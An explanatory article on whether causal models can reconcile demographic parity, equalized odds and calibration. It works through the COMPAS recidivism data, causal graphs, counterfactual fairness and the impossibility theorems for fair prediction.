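# Can a causal model reconcile demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration?

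## What do the three fairness criteria require, and what does a causal graph add?

Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration are three statistical tests of whether predictions are fair to groups that differ in a protected attribute such as race or sex. Lenders, employers and courts use predictions to decide who gets a loan, a job or release before trial. Research on algorithmic fairness began with statistical constraints like these, according to Ferrara (2026) in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. When groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, the three criteria cannot all hold except in special cases. Several authors argue that this conflict weakens or disappears under a causal model, which is a diagram of which variables influence which.

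The conflict became public through COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for American courts the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, reported that the tool erred about equally often for black and white defendants, but in opposite directions. According to a companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial cases, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. They counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants as low risk.

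Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that ProPublica had run the wrong test. It argued that a high rating should mean the same thing for a black defendant as for a white one. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that the tool met this standard. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy judges, who are the customers, but that the tool looks very different to the defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals. The two sides were using the same table of ratings and outcomes, but Northpointe looked at the share of high-rated defendants who reoffended, which is what a judge who sees a rating wants to know, while ProPublica looked at the share of defendants rated high among those who did not reoffend.

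### The three criteria on one table of counts

These are the counts that ProPublica published for the two groups.

| | Rated low | Rated higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

A is the protected attribute, here race; Y is the recorded outcome, with Y=1 for a new arrest; and R is the prediction, with R=1 for a higher-risk rating. The recorded outcome can differ from the true outcome, Y*, which is whether the person committed a crime. The base rate, P(Y=1 | A=a), is the share of a group with a new arrest. It is 51% for black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

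Demographic parity holds when every group receives each prediction equally often, so P(R=1 | A=a) is the same for every group a. The prediction is then independent of group (R ⟂ A), which means that knowing someone's group gives no information about their prediction. COMPAS is far from parity, rating 2,174 of 3,696 black defendants (59%) as higher risk, compared with 854 of 2,454 white defendants (35%). It is not clear that this gap should count against the tool, because demographic parity does not take actual outcomes into account. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A firm could satisfy it by selecting the same percentage of each group, even if it selected carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The criterion also rules out a perfectly accurate predictor when base rates differ between groups.

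Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds in its place. It requires equal treatment among people with the same outcome, meaning that P(R=1 | Y=y, A=a) is the same for every group, both for y=0 and for y=1. This can be written as the independence R ⟂ A | Y, where the bar means "among people with the same value of". For a yes/no prediction, it requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. From the table, the false positive rates are 805/1,795 = 45% and 349/1,488 = 23%, and the false negative rates are 532/1,901 = 28% and 461/966 = 48%, the same figures ProPublica reported. A perfect predictor always passes this test. But the test uses the recorded outcome as the standard for who deserves what, and *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, concedes that error rates measured against an unjust outcome are not useful. The chapter reasonably adds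 that the same objection then applies to training any model on that outcome.

Calibration requires that, among people with the same prediction, the outcome be equally frequent in every group, so P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) does not vary with a (Y ⟂ A | R). Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 1,369 of 2,174 black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%) had a new arrest. Northpointe based its defense on this comparison, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. The comparison covers only people above the cutoff, whereas the full condition Y ⟂ A | R also applies to those rated low. In that group, 532 of 1,522 black defendants (35%) and 461 of 1,600 white defendants (29%) had a new arrest.

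Whether gaps of four and six points count as "equal" depends on the tolerance allowed. Ferrara argues that auditors should run a hypothesis test instead of comparing a single number with a fixed threshold. In an ordinary two-sample test, the four-point gap is borderline significant and the six-point gap is clearly significant. COMPAS therefore meets calibration only approximately, but it misses the other two criteria by twenty points or more.

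*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how ProPublica built its data set, which kept too many reoffenders. Correcting it lowers the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error shifts the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. Surplus reoffenders don't affect a false positive rate, which is calculated only from people with no new arrest, but a predictive value includes people with and without a new arrest, so it changes whenever their proportions do. The same arithmetic produces the conflict between the criteria.

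### Scores, decisions, and two strengths of calibration

So far R has been a yes/no rating, but many tools output a score. For a score, demographic parity requires the whole distribution to match across groups, and equalized odds requires it to match across groups among people with the same outcome. If a score satisfies either criterion, so does any yes/no decision made by applying the same cutoff to everyone, as Hardt and colleagues note for equalized odds. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a looser version of equalized odds called balance, which requires only the average score to match across groups among people with the same outcome.

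Chouldechova points out that a score can be calibrated while the decisions made by applying a cutoff to it are not. Suppose the scores above the cutoff are 0.6 and 0.9, and that 60% and 90% of the people with those scores reoffend, whatever their group. One group has 80 people at 0.6 and 20 at 0.9, and the other has 20 and 80. Of the 100 people above the cutoff in each group, 66 reoffend in the first and 84 in the second, so the decision fails predictive parity by 18 percentage points even though the score is calibrated. A statement that a tool "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether it refers to the score or the decision.

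"Calibration" can also mean a stronger condition, full calibration within groups, which Kleinberg and colleagues use. It requires the score to be a correct probability in each group: of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome, among black and white defendants alike. In symbols, P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) = r. The weaker condition, Y ⟂ A | R, requires only that the outcome rate at each score be the same in every group. If half of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend in both groups, the score satisfies the weaker condition but is wrong as a probability. *Classification* proves that such a score becomes fully calibrated when each value is replaced with the outcome rate among the people who have it. The same relabeling works for every group because they all have the same rate. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so only the weaker condition makes sense for them without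 relabeling. Below, "calibration" alone means Y ⟂ A | R.

One practical argument for calibration, from Kleinberg and colleagues, is that without it, a judge who sees the same score for two defendants of different races has a reason to treat them differently. But requiring calibration often changes little, because a model trained only for accuracy tends to end up roughly calibrated by group if its inputs reveal group membership. *Classification* shows this with an off-the-shelf model that predicts income from census data.

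### Reading a causal graph

All three criteria depend only on how often each combination of A, R and Y occurs, which is eight numbers if the variables are yes/no. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious, and constructed two scenarios that yield identical numbers although most people would judge them differently. A gap in admission rates might come from an admissions officer who marks women down or from an inequality that arose long before anyone applied, and the counts can be the same in both cases. A causal graph is a way to write down which of these explanations one believes.

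Causal modeling goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, and most work on fairness follows the version that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The graph consists of variables and arrows. An arrow means direct causal influence, and no route along the arrows leads back to its start. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, use a loan example that contains everything one needs:

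hair color ← race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate

A root is a variable with no arrows into it. In this graph, race and the interest rate are roots. Calling the protected attribute a root will also imply that it shares no hidden common cause with the other variables. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward, so hair color, credit rating and repayment are descendants of race, but the interest rate is not.

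A path is a sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Two variables can be statistically dependent only if at least one path between them is open. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at people who share the same value of it. This can open or block a path, depending on how the arrows meet.

In a chain such as race → credit rating → repayment, the path is open until one conditions on the middle variable. Race predicts repayment in the population as a whole, but not among people with the same credit rating, because in this graph race is connected to repayment only through the rating.

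In a fork, such as hair color ← race → credit rating, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. Hair color helps predict credit rating without influencing it, because hair color carries information about race. Conditioning on race blocks the path.

A collider is a variable with two arrows into it, like repayment in credit rating → repayment ← interest rate. A path through a collider is closed until you condition on the collider or one of its descendants. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* borrows an example from Pearl in which a sprinkler comes on at random, regardless of the weather, and either the sprinkler or rain will wet the grass. The sprinkler normally gives no clue about rain, but if you know the grass is wet, seeing that the sprinkler is off tells you that it probably rained. Similarly, if a borrower defaults despite a low interest rate, a weak credit rating becomes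 a more likely explanation. So in this graph, the interest rate carries information about race among people who defaulted. Selection can also open a path unintentionally, because a data set that contains only approved borrowers already conditions on approval.

These rules let us check the fairness criteria by examining paths in the graph. A prediction that uses only the interest rate satisfies demographic parity, because every path from race to it runs through the collider. It fails equalized odds, because that criterion conditions on repayment, which opens the path. Baer and colleagues find this perverse, since the interest rate looked like the most innocuous input. A prediction that uses only the credit rating, with a different value for each rating, depends on race and so fails demographic parity. But it satisfies calibration, because conditioning on it blocks the chain from race to repayment.

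Two variables are independent if every path between them in the graph is blocked. An open path implies dependence only if we also assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph. Faithfulness fails when effects happen to cancel, as when one path raises a variable by six units and another lowers it by six.

### Seeing, setting, and counterfactual fairness

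Observing that A has the value a is different from setting it to a. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, illustrate this with exercise and heart health, both of which age influences. In an invented population, half the people are young, and 80% of the young exercise, compared with 20% of the old. Among the young, 90% of those who exercise have healthy hearts, compared with 80% of those who do not. Among the old, the rates are 60% and 50%. Exercise therefore adds ten percentage points at either age. But across the whole population, 84% of those who exercise have healthy hearts, compared with 56% of those who do not, a gap of 28 points, most of which is due to age.

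Setting exercise, which researchers call an intervention and write do(A=a), means deleting the arrows into A, fixing its value, and leaving every other mechanism as it was. Age then no longer decides who exercises. One averages over the ages in the whole population:

P(Y=1 | do(A=a)) = Σ P(Y=1 | A=a, C=c) P(C=c), summing over the values c of age.

That gives 75% with exercise and 65% without, so the gap is again ten points. If A is a root in the sense above, there are no arrows into A to delete and no hidden common cause, so observing A and setting A give the same distribution.

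An intervention concerns a population. A counterfactual concerns one person: what would have happened to this applicant, given everything known about them, had their protected attribute been different? Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a criterion on it. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x and attribute a,

P(R_{A←a} = r | X=x, A=a) = P(R_{A←a′} = r | X=x, A=a)

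for every prediction r and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. The subscript A←a′ marks the prediction that this person would have received with the attribute set to a′.

Computing a counterfactual requires, in addition to the graph's arrows, an equation for each variable that gives its value from its direct causes and some unobserved background factors, U. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Let the taste for red cars be X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. For a driver with A = 1 and X = 3, one first solves for U, which is 2, then sets A to 0 and recomputes X, which becomes 2. A premium that rises with X is therefore not counterfactually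 fair, because the same driver would have paid less in the other group. A premium that depends on U alone would have stayed the same. The insurer cannot observe U but can compute it as X − A, which requires knowing the driver's race. Pricing on car color without taking race into account creates the unfairness.

Kusner and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for counterfactual fairness that later arguments rely on heavily. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of non-descendants of A, because changing A does not change those inputs.

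### Four meanings of "reconcile"

A claim that causal models reconcile the three criteria can mean four things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

In the literal sense, reconciling the three criteria means satisfying them jointly, so that R ⟂ A, R ⟂ A | Y and Y ⟂ A | R all hold for a single attribute A, prediction R and recorded outcome Y. The impossibility theorems address this sense. Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved versions in which calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold when base rates differ, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

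When Kusner and colleagues call the incompatibility "irrelevant", they have in mind a changed outcome. They argue that if A is a cause of Y, one should not want to predict Y, but should instead predict a substitute that depends only on variables A does not cause. Under the model's assumptions, the substitute is independent of A, so its base rates are equal across groups and the theorems do not apply to it. They still apply when the same prediction is checked against the recorded outcome.

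A causal graph can also be used to choose among the original criteria. Chiappa and Isaac sort the causal paths from A to Y into fair and unfair. They recommend demographic parity if all the paths are unfair, and equalized odds or calibration if all are fair. They conclude that equalized odds and calibration are both the wrong test for COMPAS, and that the conflict between them therefore does not matter there. The two criteria still conflict in the counts, but this gives less reason for concern.

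Causal replacement substitutes conditions on the graph, such as counterfactual fairness, for the statistical criteria. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) offer a causal analog of demographic parity, which forbids any directed path from A to R, and a causal analog of equalized odds, which permits such paths only if they pass through Y. These conditions differ from the statistical criteria. A and R can be correlated without a directed path from A to R, for instance through a common cause, so a predictor can satisfy the causal version of demographic parity while its acceptance rates differ between the groups.

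## Why can the three criteria not hold together, and what are the exceptions?

When base rates differ, the three criteria already conflict in pairs, and each pair has its own exceptions. For a yes/no outcome, these are the conditions under which two of them can hold together:

| Criteria | Both can hold only if |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and calibration | base rates are equal |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | base rates are equal, or the prediction is unrelated to the outcome |
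| Equalized odds and calibration | base rates are equal, or the prediction determines the outcome |

When base rates differ between groups, no prediction can meet all three criteria. Even a perfect prediction fails demographic parity. The proofs use only averages and conditional probabilities.

### Demographic parity with calibration

A group's base rate is the average of the outcome rates at each prediction, weighted by how many people in the group receive that prediction:

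P(Y=1 | A=a) = Σ P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) P(R=r | A=a), summing over the predictions r.

Calibration makes the first factor the same in every group, and demographic parity makes the second factor the same. The sum is therefore the same in every group, so base rates are equal. The argument holds whether R is a score or a decision, and also for outcomes with many possible values.

Together, R ⟂ A and Y ⟂ A | R imply A ⟂ (R,Y), meaning that a person's group carries no information about their prediction and outcome taken jointly. This follows from a general rule called contraction, which *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) lists among the properties of every probability distribution. These two criteria can therefore hold together only when base rates are equal.

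In the COMPAS data, the base rates are 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a gap of 12 percentage points. If black defendants had been rearrested at the same rates as white defendants with the same rating (59% for higher risk and 29% for low risk), their base rate would have been 47%. It would have exceeded the white rate only because COMPAS rated more of them higher risk. So the departure from demographic parity accounts for about 7 of the 12 points, and the departure from calibration for the other 5. A different tool could split the gap differently, but the two parts would still add up to 12 points.

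### Demographic parity with equalized odds

Let t be the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, and f the share of people without it whom the tool flags. Equalized odds makes t and f the same in both groups. A group with base rate p then has a flag rate of pt + (1−p)f, so two groups with base rates p₁ and p₂ differ in their flag rates by

(p₁ − p₂)(t − f).

Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or t = f. If t = f, the tool flags the same share of people who will reoffend as of people who will not, so it is no better than chance at telling them apart. For a score, the same equation applies to each possible value.

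If the true positive rate t is 0.7 and the false positive rate f is 0.2 in both groups, groups with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 have flag rates of 35% and 45%, a gap of 10 points. For a perfect predictor, t is 1 and f is 0, so the gap is 20 points, the same as the difference in base rates. Among tools that satisfy equalized odds, better predictors are therefore further from demographic parity.

The proof relies on the outcome having only two values. Suppose a court distinguishes between no new offense, a minor offense and a serious one, and a tool flags 20%, 50% and 80% of people with these outcomes, respectively, in every group. The tool then satisfies equalized odds.

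| | No offense | Minor | Serious | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 + 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.50 |
| Group 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 + 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.50 |

Demographic parity also holds, even though the groups differ and the prediction is informative. Groups can differ only in how common a yes/no outcome is, but when the outcome has three values, they can also differ in how spread out their outcomes are. Here, group 1 has more people at both extremes, and the effects on its flag rate cancel.

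This exception is fragile. If group 2 had shares of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the tool would flag 53% of the group and demographic parity would fail. The exception also fails if the court records only whether the offense was serious. Among people without a serious offense, the tool flags 37% of group 1 (0.26/0.7) and 47% of group 2 (0.42/0.9), so equalized odds no longer holds. Even when the court records all three outcome values, calibration fails, because 48% of the people flagged in group 1 committed a serious offense, compared with 16% in group 2. Still, a proof for yes/no outcomes does not automatically cover predictions of income or length of stay. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the same point about regression, where the outcome is a number.

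### Equalized odds with calibration

For this pair it helps to ask what someone's prediction and outcome tell us about their group. Take all the people with prediction r and outcome y. Under equalized odds, the prediction gives no information about group once the outcome is known, so the share of black defendants among these people equals the share among everyone with outcome y. Under calibration, it also equals the share among everyone with prediction r. So for every combination of r and y that occurs,

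P(A=a | Y=y) = P(A=a | R=r).

Now suppose that at least one prediction is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For example, some people whom the tool flags reoffend and some do not. Then P(A=a | Y=1) and P(A=a | Y=0) both equal P(A=a | R=1), so they equal each other. Reoffenders and non-reoffenders therefore have the same mix of groups, which means that base rates are equal.

Many statements of this result assume that every combination of A, R and Y has positive probability. They then apply the intersection rule, under which R ⟂ A | Y and Y ⟂ A | R together imply A ⟂ (R,Y). Unlike contraction, intersection can fail when some combinations never occur, so *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* lists it only for strictly positive distributions. The positivity assumption excludes perfect prediction, because a perfect predictor never produces false positives or false negatives.

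The argument above needs only one prediction that people with both outcomes receive. If base rates differ and both criteria hold, no such prediction can exist, so each prediction must determine the outcome. This is true of a tool that is always right, and also of one that is always wrong. *Beyond Impossibility* (Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues, 2022) includes these flipped classifiers among the exceptions. They don't matter in practice, since anyone who noticed could reverse the labels.

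Having more than two outcomes again allows more exceptions. Suppose a tool identifies serious offenders without error but cannot tell minor offenders from people with no offense. In one group, 40% of people have no offense, 40% have a minor offense and 20% have a serious one. In the other group, the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%. Equalized odds holds because people with the same outcome receive the same prediction in both groups. Calibration also holds because, in both groups, everyone the tool flags is a serious offender and the rest divide evenly between the other two outcomes. Both criteria therefore hold even though the groups differ and the prediction is imperfect, but only because the tool makes no mistakes about serious offenses.

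### Chouldechova's identity

For yes/no predictions, Chouldechova expressed the conflict in one equation. Let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. In any group,

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

Suppose a tool has a false negative rate of 0.3 and a predictive value of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates of reoffending are 0.3 and 0.5. In the first group, the tool flags 210 of the 300 people who reoffend. These are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 350 people in total, and the other 140 are false positives, or 20% of the 700 people who do not reoffend. In the second group, it flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders and about 583 people in total. About 233 are false positives, or 47% of the 500 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate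 is more than twice as high in the second group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

The identity also splits the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates into three factors. The rate was 1.91 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The base-rate term p/(1−p) was 1.63 times as large for black defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended, which contributes a factor of 1.38. Its predictive value was higher for black defendants, which lowers the ratio by a factor of 0.85. If its predictive value and the share of reoffenders it flagged had been the same in both groups, the difference in base rates would still have made the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for black defendants.

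Some critics of ProPublica argued that its cutoff of 4 was too low and proposed 7. Chouldechova found that the error rates remain clearly unequal at 7 too.

Positive predictive value (PPV) concerns only the people a tool flags, so requiring it to be equal across groups allows an exception that full calibration rules out. If PPV is 1, the identity gives a false positive rate of 0 at any base rate. A tool that flags 70% of reoffenders in each group and nobody else therefore has equal PPV and equal error rates, although it misses 30% of reoffenders. Calibration still fails among the people it does not flag. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, 11% of unflagged people reoffend in the first group and 23% in the second.

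### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a corresponding result for scores. Scores can satisfy both full calibration within groups and balance, their looser version of equalized odds, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This applies to every method of assigning scores, including randomized ones, even when the designer knows the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of recorded features.

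Their proof takes two steps. Full calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Write m₁ for the average score among people with the outcome and m₀ for the average among people without it. Then p·m₁ + (1−p)·m₀ = p, which rearranges to

m₀ = p/(1−p) × (1 − m₁).

Balance makes m₀ and m₁ the same in both groups, so one pair of values must satisfy this equation for both base rates. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, m₀ must equal both 0.43(1 − m₁) and 1 − m₁. That is possible only if m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction.

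Kleinberg and colleagues add that when base rates differ, equal average scores for whole groups are incompatible with calibration and also with balance. The claim about balance needs the exception already given for a useless prediction, because giving everyone the same score satisfies balance and makes the group averages equal.

Equal base rates make the criteria compatible, but the most accurate calibrated score can still violate them. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have the outcome, and the recorded features predict it perfectly in the first group but not at all in the second. The most accurate calibrated score is then 0 or 1 for people in the first group and 0.5 for everyone in the second. This violates balance, because the scores of people with the outcome average 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The only score that meets all the criteria gives everyone 0.5,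 which ignores the first group's features.

### How much do small tolerances help?

No real tool would achieve exact equality, so Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their result. If calibration and balance hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. Here f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4), which goes to zero with ε, but slowly.

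A tolerance of 1% gives f = 0.105. With base rates 12 points apart, as in the COMPAS data, the average score among people who reoffend would then have to be at least 0.895. A tolerance of 5% gives f = 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out for a 12-point gap. The theorem proves that the conflict persists under sufficiently small deviations, but it gives little guidance at the tolerances an auditor might accept.

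Gultchin and colleagues object to the way this theorem measures near-perfect prediction. For yes/no decisions, each decision's score is the outcome rate among the people who receive it. Suppose 98 of 100 people have the outcome, and the tool flags one person with it and one without. It is right about only two people. But 97 of the 98 people it does not flag have the outcome, so not being flagged counts as a score of 0.99, and people with the outcome have a high average score. Gultchin and colleagues prove a version that uses ordinary accuracy instead. If both criteria nearly hold for yes/no decisions, then either the base rates are nearly equal, or the predictive values and the rates of correct decisions are all close to 1 or all close to 0.

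A bound in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) is easier to apply. It implies that the difference in base rates, multiplied by the average distance between score and outcome, is at most the calibration gap plus a weighted average of the two balance gaps. The calibration gap here compares how far each group's base rate lies above or below its average score. We can apply this to COMPAS by replacing the two ratings with the overall rearrest rates of the people who received them, 0.62 and 0.32. The average distance between score and outcome is then 0.46 for black defendants, so the violations must total at least 0.12 × 0.46, or about 5.5 points. The actual total is about 11 points, 5 from calibration and 6 from balance.

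Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They divided the possible error rates and predictive values into steps of one percentage point and had a solver count the combinations that satisfy the identity in two groups. When each measure had to be equal across the groups, it found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When each measure could differ by up to 10 points, it found 199,314. The totals depend on the size of the steps, so only the comparison is meaningful. When differences of up to 5 points were allowed, there were many solutions for base rates less than 20 points apart, especially when both rates were near 50%.

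Such a solution exists for base rates of 0.39 and 0.51. If the predictive values are 0.70 and 0.75 and the false negative rates are 0.30 and 0.35, the identity gives false positive rates of 0.19 and 0.23. The groups then differ by at most five percentage points on each of these three measures. The tool would have to be more reliable than COMPAS, whose predictive values were around 0.6, but it would not have to be perfect.

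However, Bell and colleagues test predictive value only among the people whom the tool flags. Among those it does not flag in this example, 19% of the first group and 32% of the second reoffend. That 13-point gap is about as large as the difference in base rates. The example comes close to satisfying equalized odds and predictive parity, but is far from satisfying calibration.

Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in five real data sets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese student records, Taiwanese loans, diabetes screening in Bangladesh, and the American Community Survey. For each outcome and protected attribute, they asked whether they could select a given number of people while keeping the ratios of false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values between 0.8 and 1.2, without lowering the overall predictive value, which they capped at 70%. In 29 of 32 cases, at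 least one selection size worked. For commuting time by race, sizes from 5% to 55% of the sample worked, although base rates differed by up to 21 points. For the German exam by urban or rural residence, no size worked. Base rates there differed by 18 points, and the overall base rate was only 11%.

The solver knew everyone's outcome when it chose whom to select, so its successes show only that a suitable set of people exists. A model would still have to find that set from the recorded features. Some of the successes also mean little because the solver selected so few people. In the diabetes data, 90% of women and 45% of men had diabetes, and the solver succeeded only when it selected 5% to 10% of the sample. With a predictive value of 70%, a selection of 5% misses about 94% of the people with diabetes. When a tool misses almost everyone with the condition, its false negative rates are nearly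 equal across groups no matter who is selected.

Another way to get closer is to require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decision based on it, as Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar do in work summarized by *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). In the earlier example, a tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of other people in both groups, which have base rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the people it flags get a score of 0.60 in the first group and 0.78 in the second, and the others get 0.14 and 0.27. These are the actual reoffending rates, apart from rounding, so the score is calibrated. A single cutoff of 0.5 reproduces the original decisions, which have equal error rates. This does not contradict the theorems, because they apply to one R at a time, and here the score fails equalized odds while the decision fails calibration.

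### Which parts of the criteria can be combined?

Equalized odds and calibration each combine two requirements, and a tool can satisfy one from each. Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, worked out which of seven definitions can hold together for yes/no predictions. The seven are demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal outcome rates among people the tool flags, equal outcome rates among those it does not flag, equal accuracy, and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives. Every pair can hold together, but only 5 of the 35 sets of three can, and no set of four can.

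Equalized odds and calibration together make up four of the seven definitions, so they cannot both hold. Demographic parity and calibration make up three, and Defrance and De Bie confirm that this set requires equal base rates. They count demographic parity and equalized odds as compatible because their test is whether the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions can vary over some range for a range of base rates. They acknowledge that the prediction is then independent of the truth.

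One of their sets of three measures already appeared in the worked example for Chouldechova's identity, where the predictive value is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.3. Both groups have the same true positive rate, predictive value and ratio of false negatives to false positives (90 to 140 in one group and 150 to 233 in the other). The false positive rate, which was ProPublica's main complaint, still differs between the groups, so a set can be as large as possible and omit the measure that matters most to the people affected.

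Combining definitions also reduces accuracy. If a tool satisfies both demographic parity and equal predictive value, for instance, its true positives must make up the same share of each group. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, that share can be at most 0.3, so the tool must miss positive cases amounting to at least 20% of the second group, even if it could have predicted every outcome correctly.

### Why the theorems bind every causal model

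The proofs start from the joint distribution of A, R and Y, which is how often each combination occurs, and none of them involves causes. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they assume nothing about the process that generated the data. Heavier policing, poverty and differences in offending would each give the COMPAS data a different causal graph, but if these graphs produce the same table of counts, COMPAS fails the same criteria by the same amounts under all of them.

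A causal assumption can therefore make the three criteria compatible only through what it implies about the joint distribution of A, R and Y, and it would have to imply equal base rates. If the data show unequal base rates, a graph that implies equal ones is wrong about the population the data describe. Graphical proofs of the impossibility reach the same conclusion by reading independences off the arrows. A causal model can still give reasons to change the question, but if the criteria conflict in the recorded A, R and Y, they also conflict in any model that fits those data.

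## What changes when the protected attribute is placed at the root of the graph?

All three criteria can hold together only if base rates are equal across groups. Placing the protected attribute A at the root of the graph does not make them equal, but if there is no selection, it means that any difference in base rates is an effect of A on the outcome. The criteria therefore conflict whenever A has such an effect.

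### From observing the attribute to setting it

When A is a root, observing it and setting it give the same distribution. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, explain why with the example of a drug. If nothing in the graph influences who takes it, the data are as good as those from a randomized experiment, and the recovery rate among people who took the drug is the rate one would see if everyone took it. For a protected attribute at the root, the same reasoning gives

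P(Y=1 | A=a) = P(Y=1 | do(A=a)).

The left side is the base rate of group a. The right side is the share of the whole population that would have the outcome if everyone had the value a. A has no total effect on the distribution of Y if that share is the same for every a. Because the two sides are equal, this happens exactly when all groups have the same base rate. The total effect includes every directed path from A to Y, so an effect of race on rearrest could run through policing, income or schooling.

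*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) gives a formula that holds wherever A is in the graph. The observed gap between two groups equals the total effect of A plus a spurious part, which comes from the difference between observing A and setting it. The spurious part is zero when A is a root, so the observed gap equals the total effect.

The spurious part of the gap between groups can be large when A is not a root. Suppose half of a population grew up in a poor town, where 80% of people belong to group 1, compared with 20% elsewhere. In both groups, 70% of people from the poor town default on loans, compared with 30% of the others. Group 1 then has a default rate of 62% and group 0 a rate of 38%. Changing someone's group would not change their risk, so the whole 24-point gap is spurious.

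The root assumption rules out explanations of this kind. If we applied it to the COMPAS data and assumed no selection, the 12-point gap in rearrest rates would have to be an effect of race through some causal path, but the size of the gap would not change. Kusner and colleagues rely on the same inference when they set aside the conflict between the criteria. They expect demographic attributes to share no hidden common cause with the outcome, and conclude that if A and Y are associated, A must be a cause of Y.

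### When do all three criteria hold?

The three criteria all hold exactly when A ⟂ (R,Y). Demographic parity and calibration together imply this independence, as already shown with the contraction rule. Conversely, if A ⟂ (R,Y), the table of predictions by outcomes has the same proportions in every group, so the groups also have the same acceptance rates, error rates and predictive values.

When the protected attribute A is a root of the graph, observing A at a given value and setting it to that value give the same joint distribution of R and Y. All three criteria therefore hold together if and only if setting A to a different value would leave that distribution unchanged.

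When A is a root, every other variable that is not a descendant of A is independent of it, because every path between them is blocked. Each such path starts with an arrow pointing away from A. If all the other arrows pointed the same way, the variable would be a descendant, so at least one arrow points back. The first change of direction creates a collider, which blocks the path. The same argument applies to several variables jointly, so if neither R nor Y is a descendant of A, then A ⟂ (R,Y) and all three criteria hold.

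The converse also holds under faithfulness. A directed path from A to R or Y contains no collider, so it is open, and A would be statistically dependent on the variable at its end. With A at the root, no selection and faithfulness, the three criteria therefore all hold if and only if A influences neither the prediction nor the outcome.

Few recorded features meet this condition. Saravanakumar (2020), in *The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness*, observes that most protected attributes have no parents in the graph and have descendants throughout it. A prediction can still use these descendants if it removes the effect of A from them. In Kusner and colleagues' insurance example, race influences car color but not accidents. They show that, in a linear model, an ordinary regression of accidents on color and race gives race just enough weight to cancel its effect on color. The prediction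 then depends only on aggressiveness and satisfies both demographic parity and equal true positive rates.

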